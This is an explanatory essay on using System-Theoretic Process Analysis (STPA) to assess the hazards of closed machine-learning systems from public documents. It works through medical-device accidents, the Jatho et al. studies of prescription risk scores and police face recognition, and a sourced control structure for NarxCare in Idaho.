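# Hazard Analysis of a Proprietary AI System from Public Sources

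## How hazard analysis works, and what a closed system hides

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to harm, so that people can prevent it. *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes it as "investigating an accident before it happens". Engineers do this for aircraft, nuclear power plants and hospital equipment, usually with access to the system's drawings, designers and operators.

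Many machine-learning systems that affect people are closed, meaning that a company or an agency has put them into use but outsiders cannot inspect the code, the data or the internal records. One example is NarxCare, a product of the US company Bamboo Health, which shows doctors and pharmacists a patient's record of controlled drugs together with risk scores. A patient group, a journalist or an academic who wants to know how such a system could hurt people has to start from public sources, which here include any record that an outsider can lawfully obtain. Whether those sources are a good enough start depends on what information a hazard analysis requires.

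### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

A component is reliable when it keeps doing what its specification requires. A system is safe when it does not cause losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrongful arrest. Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault tree analysis, treat reliability and safety as nearly the same. They break a system into parts or chains of events, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the estimates.

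Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for working engineers, accept that this approach worked well enough for the electromechanical machines of earlier decades. But the arithmetic only works if parts fail at random and independently of each other. Software doesn't fail that way, because a program given the same input will do the same thing every time, whether right or wrong.

Their handbook gives an example from Washington State, where car ferries connect the coastal islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove onto the ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though every part had worked. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in much the same way. Its software had to shut down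 the descent engines at touchdown, but the sensors on its legs gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected that signal, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the ground.

Nancy Leveson makes the same point with the example of a gun in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. A gun fired in an empty desert is both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded mall makes it unsafe without changing its reliability.

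A vendor's accuracy figure, even a correct one, describes a component and is little help in judging harm. Some of what makes a system dangerous lies outside the component, in how people use it and what they do with its output. Anyone studying a closed system from outside may find that part easier to observe.

Leveson devised System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, on this basis. It looks for inadequate control and treats broken parts as only one form of it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They teach the method, so their claim deserves some caution. The older methods are also still used. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* counts six studies that used STPA and eleven that used fault trees. Engineers have applied STPA in aviation, defence and nuclear power, and according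 to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) they have recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI models.

### The four steps, with a nurse and a pump

On July 31, 2006, a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer received fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, as an outpatient in Canada. A portable pump was supposed to deliver 5,250 mg over four days. It delivered the whole dose in four hours, and she died 22 days later. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) traces the overdose to the pump's rate setting, which was 28.8 millilitres per hour instead of 1.2 because the daily volume had been entered as the hourly volume.

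Their inquiry looked back at an accident. STPA looks forward, so suppose that an analyst had come to the clinic a month earlier.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and identifies the hazards that lead to them. Here the losses include a patient's death or injury (L-1) and cancer that goes untreated (L-2). A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. H-1 could be "the patient receives the drug faster than the doctor ordered", which leads to L-1, and H-2 could be "the patient receives too little of the drug", which leads to L-2. "Pump failure" and "distracted nurse" are possible causes of a hazard, not hazards themselves, and naming causes this early tends to make the analyst overlook others. A hazard must also be something that the people running the system can control. Fluorouracil had no antidote, and no clinic could change that,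 so the lack of an antidote is one of the worst-case conditions.

Analysts can choose which losses to consider. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a set of guidelines for using STPA on machine-learning systems, starts from the observation that many of the harms these systems cause go beyond death and physical damage.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and information coming back up. The doctor is near the top and sends an order to the nurse. The nurse sets the pump's rate and starts it, and the pump drives the drug into the patient. Any person, organisation or program that issues such commands is a controller, and the commands are control actions. Feedback is the information a controller receives about the process it controls, such as the reading on the pump or a call from a patient who feels ill. Each controller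 also has a process model, which represents the process it controls. A nurse's process model consists of beliefs, and a program's consists of stored values. An arrow on the diagram means only that a command can travel that way, not that it will be carried out.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which that can happen:

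1. The controller does not provide the action. The nurse does not stop the pump although the bag is emptying far too fast.
2. The controller provides it, and providing it is dangerous. The nurse sets a rate above the one the order requires.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The nurse corrects the rate when most of the drug is already in the patient.
4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The pump stops driving the fluid on the second day of four.

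They call the list provably complete and place a wrong amount, such as the 28.8, under the second heading. Analysts still adapt the list. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) replaced the question about duration with one about quantity (too much, too little) when they looked at how developers build a risk score.

A well-written unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to the hazard. For the clinic it might read:

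> The nurse (controller) provides (type) a rate setting above 1.2 mL/h (action) while the bag holds a four-day dose of fluorouracil (context) [H-1].

The entry has to state the context because the same setting could be correct with a different bag. Two mistakes are common. "The nurse sets a rate that kills the patient" replaces the context with the outcome, which gives a designer nothing to act on. "The nurse enters 28.8 in the belief that it is the hourly rate" replaces the actual conditions with a cause, and causes belong to a later step. The analyst also cannot remove an entry just because a safeguard exists, since safeguards can fail, as the clinic's double-check did.

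The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller could issue an unsafe action or why a safe one might not take effect. A controller can go wrong because it breaks down, its rule for deciding is bad, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model is false. Leveson's column names a false process model as the most common cause.

At the clinic, the rule for deciding the pump rate was a bedside calculation in which the milligrams were divided by days, then hours, then concentration. Leaving out the hours gives 28.8. The nurse was then supposed to check the result against the pharmacy label, but the label listed both an hourly rate and a 24-hour rate, and the wrong answer matched the 24-hour one. Dobish and colleagues also list the lack of feedback from the pump among the causes. The same wrong rate was entered when testers at another cancer centre tried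 the same pump with the same label information, which makes it hard to attribute the death to one person's carelessness.

The other kind of scenario starts with a correct command. The nurse enters 1.2, but the drug flows at the wrong rate, perhaps because a part of the pump has worn out. These scenarios bring ordinary component failure back into the analysis.

### What each step needs to know

ISMP Canada, a non-profit body for medication safety, had broad access to the site for its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007). The full report describes a three-day visit, a review of internal documents, and interviews with executives, nurses, doctors, pharmacy staff and the manager responsible for the equipment. The team also watched people work and had an engineer test the pump. The report lists 16 causal factors, none of which would have killed the patient alone.

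An outsider with the pump's manual and the published treatment protocol could probably have written the unsafe control action above. It would have been much harder to find out that the label showed two rates and that the doctor's order did not include the rate to be programmed.

Analyses done before any accident draw on the same kind of knowledge. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a clinic studied equipment it was about to start using. Its team of physicists and dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses) was trained by the vendor, took part in the treatments, and continued the analysis through the first year of use. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) advises every team to include at least one expert who knows the system well.

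The table sets the needs of each step against what an outsider to a closed machine-learning system normally lacks.

| Step | What the analyst needs to know | What an outsider normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Whom the system affects, what they would find unacceptable, where the system's boundary lies, what has gone wrong before | Incident records |
| Control structure | Who commands whom, who is responsible for what, what information comes back | Internal procedures, including those for building and updating the model |
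| Unsafe control actions | Each command and its settings, and the real conditions in which it would be dangerous | Thresholds; logs of what the system put out and what users did next |
| Loss scenarios | How each controller decides, what it believes, how commands and feedback go astray | Code, training data, thresholds, logs, incident records, internal procedures |

Thresholds are the cut-off values at which a program changes its output, for instance from no warning to a warning. Logs are the records a system keeps of its own operation. Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model derives its rules, and they are the only item on the list that the infusion pump lacks. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root causes when a system contains no machine learning. With a learned model,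 the cause may lie in the examples its developers chose, but most STPA studies of such systems have looked only at what happens after deployment.

The gaps widen from the top of the table to the bottom, but an analysis can still start. Leveson and Thomas ask for only one controller, one control action and one controlled process before the search for unsafe actions begins, and they expect engineers to work with an incomplete control structure early in a project. An early design has gaps because some decisions haven't been made yet, and the analysis can help engineers make them. In a closed system, those decisions have already been made, and an outside analyst has to find out what they were or guess.

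An organization can also be only partly inside a system. A hospital that buys a scoring program knows its own procedures but may know nothing about the vendor's code, and the vendor may know little about how nurses use the score.

### Public sources, and the question they raise

An operating manual describes what a system displays and how to use it. Workflow documents give the order in which staff are supposed to do a task, such as the checks a pharmacist makes before handing over a drug, and training documents cover the same material for new staff. A patent is a public description of an invention, which its owner files in return for exclusive rights. Laws and regulations establish who must or may use a system, and for what purpose. Testimony is what company officers, officials or experts tell a legislature or a court. Court records are the filings, exhibits and rulings from a lawsuit. API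 documentation lists the requests that other programs can send to a system through its application programming interface, and the form of the system's responses.

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) used most of these in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* to analyze two systems whose data they could not see. Incident records are sometimes public as well. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) draws on open databases of recalls and adverse events, but these cover medical devices and would not help with, say, a police face-recognition system.

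There are three views on how far an outsider can work out from such records how a closed system might cause harm. The first is that public documents are enough for an effective hazard analysis. The second is that outside testing is also needed, which means learning about the system from its outputs or from a model rebuilt from its published description. The third is that the analysis requires inside access to the developer's or operator's model, data, logs, staff or internal documents.

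## The case that public documents are enough

The view that public documents are enough rests largely on two studies by Edgar Jatho, Logan Mailloux, Joshua Kroll and others, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In 2022 they analyzed a risk score for prescription drugs, of the kind NarxCare displays. In 2023 they published a revised version of that analysis and a new analysis of a face-recognition system for police. They worked mostly from public documents and had no direct access to the prescription score or the police version of the face-recognition system.

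They explain that this was possible because STPA works from the top down. An analyst begins with the losses and adds detail only as far as the reasoning requires. Failure mode and effects analysis, an older method, requires a list of the components because it begins with them and considers how each could fail.

### Starting before a design exists

Like an outside analyst, an engineer at the start of a project has no code, data or logs to study. Usually the engineer has only a document in ordinary language describing what the system is for and who will do what. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA at this stage. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson (2018) uses STPA to write general safety requirements first, then refines them as the engineers make decisions.

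*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) examines a plan to reorganize US air traffic so that aircraft follow computed paths that fix where each one should be at every moment. The system did not exist yet, so Fleming and Leveson worked from a description of how it would operate. They went through the description passage by passage, decided whether each thing mentioned would issue commands, carry them out, receive them or measure something, and joined the pieces into a control structure.

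Fleming and Leveson found a conflict between two duties of air traffic controllers, who had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart and direct stray aircraft back to their paths. If a second aircraft was in the way, ordering the first back to its path would violate the separation requirement. Fleming and Leveson therefore required that separation take precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. An earlier analysis of the same plan, using a conventional method, had named "human error" as the cause of a hazard on the controllers' side and recommended "extensive testing" against software errors.

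The requirement applies however anyone later writes the software. One can read an outsider's analysis of a closed system the same way, as a list of circumstances that a safe version of the product would have to rule out. The list does not establish whether the version in use rules them out, but the company can respond to it or decline to. The outsider may also have more information than the engineer did, because a product in use has a manual, laws that apply to it, and users who complain.

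Fleming and Leveson also cite an estimate from the defense community that 70 to 80 percent of the decisions affecting safety are made in the early concept stage. If that were true of machine learning, a good description of the concept would tell an outsider about most of those decisions. But the estimate dates from 1984 and comes from work on aircraft, and a learned model gets much of its behavior from data that its developers choose later. Fleming and Leveson also consider STPA more useful once a design has some detail, and they used their own variant of it for the air traffic plan. Leveson and Thomas, writing three years later, do not repeat that reservation.

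The other half of the argument is that many losses arise from how people, rules and the model interact, and much of this interaction is publicly documented. For a prescription score, for example, state law determines when a doctor must consult it, the manual shows what appears on the screen, and a pharmacy's written workflow sets out what the pharmacist should do next.

### The Therac-25 investigation

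Outsiders reconstructed a proprietary system from public records long before STPA existed. That system was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died as a result.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to move a filter into the beam to weaken it. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive far too much radiation. Its predecessor had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL relied on software for many of these safeguards in the Therac-25.

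In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what had happened from what they describe as publicly available documents. There had never been an official investigation. Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, lists the sources as lawsuits and depositions (sworn pre-trial testimony), government records, and correspondence and other material from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The records came from both Canadian and US regulators.

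AECL claimed proprietary rights to the software design, but the accidents, repairs and later design changes had produced many documents. Leveson and Turner used them to build what they call "a rough picture" of the program, though it is fairly detailed. One person had written the software over several years, reusing parts of an older machine's code. Several of the program's tasks read and changed the same stored values without proper coordination, so the outcome could depend on which task reached them first. These faults, known as race conditions, played an important part in the accidents.

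AECL had complete access to its own machine but understood it less well, because it was looking in the wrong place. Its safety analysis of March 1983 apparently left out software errors, yet it gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still claimed that its repair had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. At a user meeting, its quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

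But most of these documents existed only because the machine had already injured people. An analyst who studied it when it came on the market in late 1982 would have had little more than the manuals. According to an FDA memorandum, the operator's manual did not mention the error codes. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw the message "Malfunction 54", took it for one of the machine's usual interruptions, and pressed the key to proceed. The patient died of complications from the overdose five months later.

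Even the court records left gaps. Leveson and Turner had to infer most of what they wrote about AECL's software development, management and quality control, and they warn that they may have missed some factors. They could learn nothing about the programmer's background. Much of what became known about the software came from the physicist at the Tyler hospital, who had access to the machine. The investigators were also not complete outsiders. *References for Therac-25 Case* (2003), an annotated bibliography, describes their report as the work of an expert witness in the lawsuits.

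### The prescription score

The 2022 study examined a system in daily use. A prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP, is a US state's database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. In many states, software uses these records to give each patient a risk score. In an informal search of state websites and press releases, Jatho and colleagues confirmed such scores in 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia). Five of the seven largest US pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use one.

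Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an expert on STPA did the analysis in a two-week sprint. They prepared by reading Leveson's textbook and the handbook and watching training videos. Their sources were state-issued operating manuals, pharmacy workflows, legal requirements and training documents. They cite the manuals for Indiana and Texas. Appriss Health, as Bamboo Health was then called, published the Texas one. They also drew on research by Angela Kilby, who had built and tested models on similar data, so even this study did not rely on documents alone.

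The team began with about 30 losses. Some are obvious, such as a patient's death or untreated pain. Others take more thought. Doctors might pay more for liability insurance, for example, and patients who cannot get treatment legally might look for it illegally, which the team called "behavior herding". They then grouped the losses into five:

1. Death, injury or disability
2. Disparity of benefits or harms between groups
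3. Social or economic injury
4. Damage to the quality of healthcare
5. Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment

From these they derived 10 hazards. Doctors could prescribe too much (H1) or too little (H2). A patient could get an inappropriate score (H3, which the team split into too high and too low), or the score could leak (H4). The data could be problematic or biased (H5). A doctor could abandon the patient (H6), and the patient could fail to get the most effective treatment (H7) or give up on the medical system (H8). There could also be too many false positives (H9) or false negatives (H10). The 2023 paper counts 11 hazards, apparently because it treats the two versions of H3 as separate.

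The control structure had seven main loops, and the team analyzed the two they found most interesting. In the patient care loop, the scoring program is the controller, the score is its control action, and data about the patient are the feedback. The team's list of these data includes prescriptions, diagnoses, the choice of doctor and pharmacy, arrest history, method of payment and prescriptions for pets, and it ends with a question mark. Their notes on the pharmacist also leave open how anyone audits pharmacists for their part in the system.

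In the data decisions loop, the controller is the development team, and its control actions are early choices about the model. These include choosing the features, which are the facts about a patient that the model uses, and the objective function, which is the quantity the model is trained to maximize or minimize.

The two loops yielded 13 unsafe control actions, four in patient care and nine in data decisions. Five appear below, with the hazard numbers written out where there is room.

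| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Not provided: the score defaults to zero for a patient susceptible to addiction | Over-prescribing (H1) |
| Risk score | Too low | Over-prescribing (H1), inappropriate score (H3), false negatives (H10) |
| Risk score | Too high | Under-prescribing (H2), score too high (H3A), abandonment (H6), less effective treatment (H7), patient gives up (H8), false positives (H9) |
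| Choice of features | Too few or too little | H1 to H3, H6 to H10 |
| Objective function | Provided | H1 to H3, H5 to H10 |

The entry on the missing score is the best of them. It has a context, and a doctor could act on it tomorrow by not treating a zero as reassurance. Most of the other cells contain only hazard numbers, without the context that Leveson and Thomas require. Written out in full, the entry on a score that is too high might read:

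> The scoring program (controller) provides too high (type) a risk score (action) for a patient who has severe pain and takes the drugs as prescribed (context) [H-2, H-6].

An outsider could write that sentence from the manual and some medical knowledge. The entry on the objective function is much less informative because it leads to every hazard on the list except a leaked score.

Jatho and colleagues most emphasize a mismatch between the system's purpose and the model's target. The public case for the scores was that they would reduce addiction and overdose deaths. The team concludes that the model's target is instead to minimize drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. These aims can conflict, because a patient who loses a legal supply may turn to a more dangerous one.

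In support, the team points out that prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted PDMPs, while the overdose death rate kept rising. Too much else changed in those years for these trends to be strong evidence, and in 2022 the team wrote only that the statistics do not refute the possibility. The premise that the model is about diversion is also doubtful, since both papers quote a description of its key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death".

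Their analysis of the pressure on doctors is more convincing, and it doesn't require the code, only the rules and an idea of what doctors fear. They say the system also tracks how much each doctor prescribes and the average score of the doctor's patients. A doctor who crosses certain thresholds gets a warning letter, and state law may require a report to the police. A doctor with many high-scoring patients therefore has a reason to drop some of them, whatever treatment they need. To find such effects, the team suggests also examining the control loop in the opposite direction, since doctors can change their behavior to influence the score. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

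In the 2023 version, Jatho and colleagues add that only 11 percent of the patients with the top 1 percent of scores were true positives. That number comes from Kilby's models, not from any manual.

The team also had the benefit of hindsight. They chose a case in which others had already identified social and ethical risks, and they acknowledge that the mismatch between purpose and target was known. They argue that STPA revealed the mismatch in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed a lot of work to find it. But people who know the answer will find it sooner. Leveson and Thomas report better evidence for STPA in general. In some comparisons, unlike in the prescription study, the analysts knew nothing of a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause.

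### Face recognition in police work

Four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert carried out the second analysis, and four of the five had also worked on the prescription score. They used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and API documentation. They also requested limited access to the system for evaluation but report no tests of their own. The paper's main text does not name the vendor but describes it as a US company with more than 30 billion photos in its database, and the references point to Clearview AI.

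Testimony can supply facts that no vendor would publish. An FBI official told a House committee that one of the bureau's photo systems had received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, or almost 9,000 a month. Jatho and colleagues also calculate that if police applied a system with 99.9 percent accuracy to each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. The vendor advertised accuracy above 99 percent for all demographic groups, but error rates could still differ between groups, from 0.1 percent for one to close to 1 percent for another.

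The team listed nine losses. Four are societal, such as a loss of justice, and five fall on individuals, such as physical harm or a job missed because of a wrongful arrest. They then identified 21 hazards. By a rough count, seven concern what police do with the system, including the issue of a wrongful warrant, an investigator's misplaced confidence in the results, and the use of altered photographs. The rest concern the photos, the matching or attacks on the system. Some entries would not pass the handbook's test for a hazard. "Operator error / training deficiency" is a cause rather than a hazard, like the distracted nurse and the biased data on the prescription list.

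The control structure has two sides, with operation on one and development on the other, and both act on the face-recognition algorithm at the bottom. The team concentrated on development. They divided it into three loops, for decisions about the problem and the data, decisions about the model, and deployment with monitoring and audit. The three loops produced 32 unsafe control actions, among them these:

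| Developers' control action | How it becomes unsafe | Hazards include |
|---|---|---|
| Define social and ethical measures of success | Not provided | Wrongful warrant, misplaced confidence in results, false match |
| Update the database and the model | Too seldom | Outdated images, perpetrator not in the database |
| Update the database and the model | Too often | Tampered photos, mislabeled photos |
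| Set the match threshold and the number of candidates shown | Too high | False match |
| Set thresholds for alerts and corrective action | Too low | Alarm fatigue (no hazard number given) |

In one loss scenario described by Jatho and colleagues, the developers define success without considering what it means to accuse an innocent person. The accuracy figures that accompany a search result then give the investigator no reason to doubt it. The system returns someone who looks very much like the person in the photograph, an unsuspecting witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain a warrant for the wrong person. The losses include that person's opportunities and confidence in the justice system.

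This scenario is plausible, and it is useful because it connects a decision in an office with an arrest much later. According to the paper, the analysis yields such scenarios "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection", but that seems too strong. All 32 entries are actions by developers, not by investigators, witnesses or judges, so somebody had to think of the later part of the scenario.

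The choice of loops is also the main limit of the study. The 32 entries cover how a company selects its training data, sets its thresholds and audits its results. Outsiders cannot see these activities, though they can learn a fair amount about how police use face recognition. For example, the entry on not updating the database often enough describes a mistake that any developer could make, but doesn't indicate whether this company makes it. This part of the analysis therefore models developers in general. Nine of the prescription study's 13 entries have the same problem.

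The general model may sometimes not fit the product. In the entry on match thresholds, a value that is too high leads to false matches. This is correct if the threshold is the maximum difference allowed between two faces, but if it is the minimum similarity required, a value that is too high leads to missed matches instead. An analyst would have to know which kind the product uses. Still, a police department about to buy such a system could turn most of the 32 entries into questions for the vendor.

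### What the documents were sufficient for

Both papers call the systems they model "notional". The prescription score is modeled on those used in many states but is not presented as NarxCare itself, and the face-recognition system is a similar composite of what the sources describe. When Jatho and colleagues write that the documents "proved sufficient", they mean sufficient to explore effectively whether STPA works on social and ethical harms. Anyone who cites the studies as proof that outsiders can analyze a particular closed product claims more than the authors did.

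The authors warn that an STPA is limited by the expertise of the people who do it, and their descriptions of the two teams mention no doctor, pharmacist or police officer. An outside group could recruit all three without the vendor's help, so this shortcoming has nothing to do with secrecy.

After working on the 2022 study, Shalaleh Rismani took a different approach with two colleagues in *From Silos to Systems*. They chose systems whose developers they could work with closely, and they describe access to design decisions and development processes as "essential". For an insulin system, that meant monthly meetings with researchers over eight months. For a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, however, Rismani held one preliminary meeting with the developers and otherwise relied mainly on a published paper about the project. Few vendors of closed systems publish anything that detailed.

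## Building a control structure from documents, step by step

Jatho and colleagues modeled a composite of the prescription scores that many states use. Modeling one product in one state is stricter, because each part of the model is either right or wrong about a real system. The example below is NarxCare in Idaho, where the state publishes the vendor's manual and has a short rule on checking the prescription database.

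### The documents and the labels

The manual is Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview*, version 1.0, dated September 14, 2023. It describes the product in general and does not give Idaho's settings. One passage on patient leaflets refers to an agency in Massachusetts, so Bamboo Health probably wrote the text for several states.

NarxCare displays two kinds of score. The three Narx Scores cover narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. In each, the first two digits show how the patient's exposure ranks against that of other people in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions. The Overdose Risk Score runs from 0 to 999 and comes from a statistical model of overdose deaths.

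The law is in the Idaho Legislature's *Issuing, distributing, and dispensing of controlled substances*, section 37-2722(f) of the state code. Before prescribing an opioid painkiller or a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) to an outpatient, the prescriber or a delegate must review the patient's last 12 months in the database for signs of diversion or misuse. The law exempts hospital inpatients, patients in hospice care or skilled nursing homes, patients treated at the scene of an emergency or in an ambulance, and prescriptions meant to last three days or less. It does not mention scores or require pharmacists to check the database.

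Every entry in the model gets a source, with its date and version, and one of three labels. An entry is *stated* if a document contains it outright. It is *inferred* if it follows from documents by steps that the analyst writes down. It is *assumed* if the analyst needs it to continue but has no document for it. This scheme is proposed here and is not a standard part of STPA. Gaps that nobody can fill stay in the model as questions, as they did in the 2022 study.

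The first entry that needs a label is the claim that Idaho uses NarxCare, since the statute does not name the product. The Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *AWARxE* page, which is about accounts for the state database, offers users a NarxCare manual. *List of State PMPs Participating with Bamboo*, compiled by a separate company, ScriptSure, lists Idaho under "PMP Gateway with NarxCare". PMP Gateway is Bamboo Health's service for connecting state databases to clinics' health-record systems. Together these sources are good grounds for the entry, which is labeled "inferred", but they don't establish which version Idaho runs or what any particular clinic sees.

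### From sentences to parts of a model

Fleming and Leveson went through their air traffic document passage by passage, and the same approach works for a manual. For each sentence, the analyst asks who acts, on whom or what, and whether the sentence describes a command, feedback, or a limit on what someone may do.

The passage on "Additional State Indicators" describes warnings that appear on a patient's report when the record passes some threshold. According to Bamboo Health, the administrator of each state's database configures these indicators, which makes the administrator a controller. The control action is choosing the indicators and their thresholds, and the controlled process is what NarxCare displays. The manual lists five common types, such as a limit on the daily opioid dose, but each state chooses its own values, so Idaho's values enter the model as an open question.

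It would be easy to conclude that the state sets every threshold. But the manual also describes three default indicators, which administrators do not configure:

- more than 5 providers of controlled drugs in any 365-day period
- more than 4 pharmacies dispensing such drugs in any 90-day period
- an average of more than 40 MME over the previous two years, together with prescriptions totaling more than 100 MME at any time in those years

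MME stands for morphine milligram equivalents, a unit that expresses doses of different opioids as the equivalent dose of morphine. The dosage rule is unclear as written. *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators*, a guide on North Dakota's database site, gives the 40 MME as a daily average. Someone who averages 40 MME a day for two years receives about 29,200 MME in total. If the 100 MME were also a total over time, that person would pass it within three days, so the second condition only makes a difference if it means the dose on a single day. The daily reading is therefore an inference for the 40 and a sensible assumption for the 100.

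Who controls the defaults is also less settled than the 2023 manual suggests. If the states do not configure them, Bamboo Health presumably does. In version 2.0 of Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), the state administrator configures them. On Bamboo Health's help page *State Indicators*, they appear "if enabled by the PDMP". A second Bamboo Health help page describes them as set by the PDMP and gives their number as five, but lists fewer. The numbers for providers and pharmacies are the same everywhere. The most likely explanation is that states can switch the defaults on or off but do not choose the numbers. This is an inference that a state administrator could refute.

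According to the manual, NarxCare can automatically return its scores to the system that requested them as discrete data (separate values that other software can store and display). Many systems place the scores in the patient header or beside the vital signs, and Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. In the model, the scores are feedback because they give the prescriber information about the patient.

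The 2022 study modeled the score as a control action rather than as feedback. The manual supports treating it as feedback, and so do Bamboo Health's slides, *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023), which state that NarxCare "does not make clinical recommendations". But if prescribers treat a high score as an instruction, it works as a control action whatever the vendor intended. No manual can show whether prescribers do this, so the entry reads "feedback, by intended use".

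The last kind of sentence sets a limit. The 2023 manual warns seven times that nobody should use the information as "sole justification" for providing or refusing medication, which is a constraint on prescribers and pharmacists.

### Who enforces the warning?

Leveson and Thomas describe a controller as enforcing constraints through control actions and feedback. To enforce the "sole justification" rule, someone would have to be able to find out that a prescriber had relied on the score alone and then act on it, but the manual doesn't name anyone to do this.

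The Idaho Legislature's *Filing prescriptions* requires the state to keep a log of who requested information from the database, what they received and when. According to the Idaho Board of Pharmacy's *PDMP Mandatory Checking Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), at each inquiry the system tracks compliance with the duty to check the database, so prescribers need not document it themselves. Enforcement of that duty was to be educational at first, according to the board's older *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program (PDMP) FAQs*, and this period of discretion ended on March 31, 2023.

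The log can therefore reveal a prescriber who never looks, but one who refuses the prescription after reading only the score leaves the same entry as a colleague who studied the whole history.

The penalties do not fill the gap. A person can get up to six months in jail or a $2,000 fine for obtaining data under false pretenses, disclosing it to the wrong people or failing to protect a password. The slides *PDMP Overview* (2023) show a board rule that restricts use outside a professional's scope of practice, but deciding on a prescription is within a doctor's scope.

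Another law may hinder enforcement. The Idaho Legislature's *Prescription tracking program* protects people who properly hold database information from lawsuits over their "use of, or reliance on" it, unless there was malice, criminal intent, gross negligence or similarly reckless conduct. Someone sued by a patient over a refusal could invoke this protection, though it is also unclear how a court would apply it to a score.

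Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* describes the nearest thing to a remedy. Patients who believe a provider has wrongly denied them a controlled drug can speak to the provider, the state's PDMP administrator or the medical board. This gives the system some feedback after a refusal, but only if the patient complains. Bamboo Health does not describe what the administrator or the board would do next.

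None of these documents names a mechanism that enforces the warning. The proper entry is "none found", because a mechanism might exist elsewhere. Medical boards, for example, have general powers over their members. According to Bamboo Health's *Gateway Integration Welcome Packet* for Idaho, clinics that connect their health-record systems also sign a license agreement, which could contain a rule on how to use the scores.

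### The structure on one page

The control structure also needs the state as a controller, because Idaho's tracking law allows it to send clinicians reports they did not request and to pass information to licensing boards and the police. According to *PDMP Overview*, a statistics page from the Idaho Board of Pharmacy, a patient meets the threshold for such a report after obtaining controlled drugs from at least four practitioners and at least two dispensers in a month. Until 2020, the threshold was five practitioners and three dispensers. The thresholds for these reports are therefore public, unlike those for the state indicators.

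The table runs roughly from the top of the structure to the bottom.

| No. | From → to | What passes | Source and label | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legislature → prescriber | Command: review 12 months of history | Idaho Legislature, § 37-2722(f), amended 2026. Stated | How thorough must the review be? |
| 2 | State administrator → NarxCare | Command: choose state indicators and thresholds | Bamboo Health, manual 1.0, Sept. 14, 2023. Stated | What has Idaho chosen? |
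| 3 | Bamboo Health → NarxCare | Command: set the default indicators and score formulas | Bamboo Health, manual 1.0. Inferred | Does anyone outside the company approve changes? |
| 4 | State → police and licensing boards | Information for investigations | Idaho Legislature, § 37-2730A, amended 2025. Stated | Does it include scores? |
| 5 | State → prescriber and pharmacist | Feedback: unrequested report on a patient | Idaho Board of Pharmacy, undated, criteria from 2020. Stated | How soon does it arrive? |
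| 6 | Bamboo Health → prescriber and pharmacist | Limit: a score is not a sole justification | Bamboo Health, manual 1.0. Stated | Who enforces it? |
| 7 | Prescriber → patient | Command: prescribe, change, stop or refuse a drug | Bamboo Health, FAQ, undated. Stated | Does anyone record the reason for a refusal? |
| 8 | Pharmacist → patient | Command: dispense or refuse | Idaho Legislature, § 37-2726, amended 2026. Inferred | Do employers require a look at the score? |
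| 9 | Patient → prescriber | Feedback: what happened after a refusal | No document. Assumed | Does the patient come back? |
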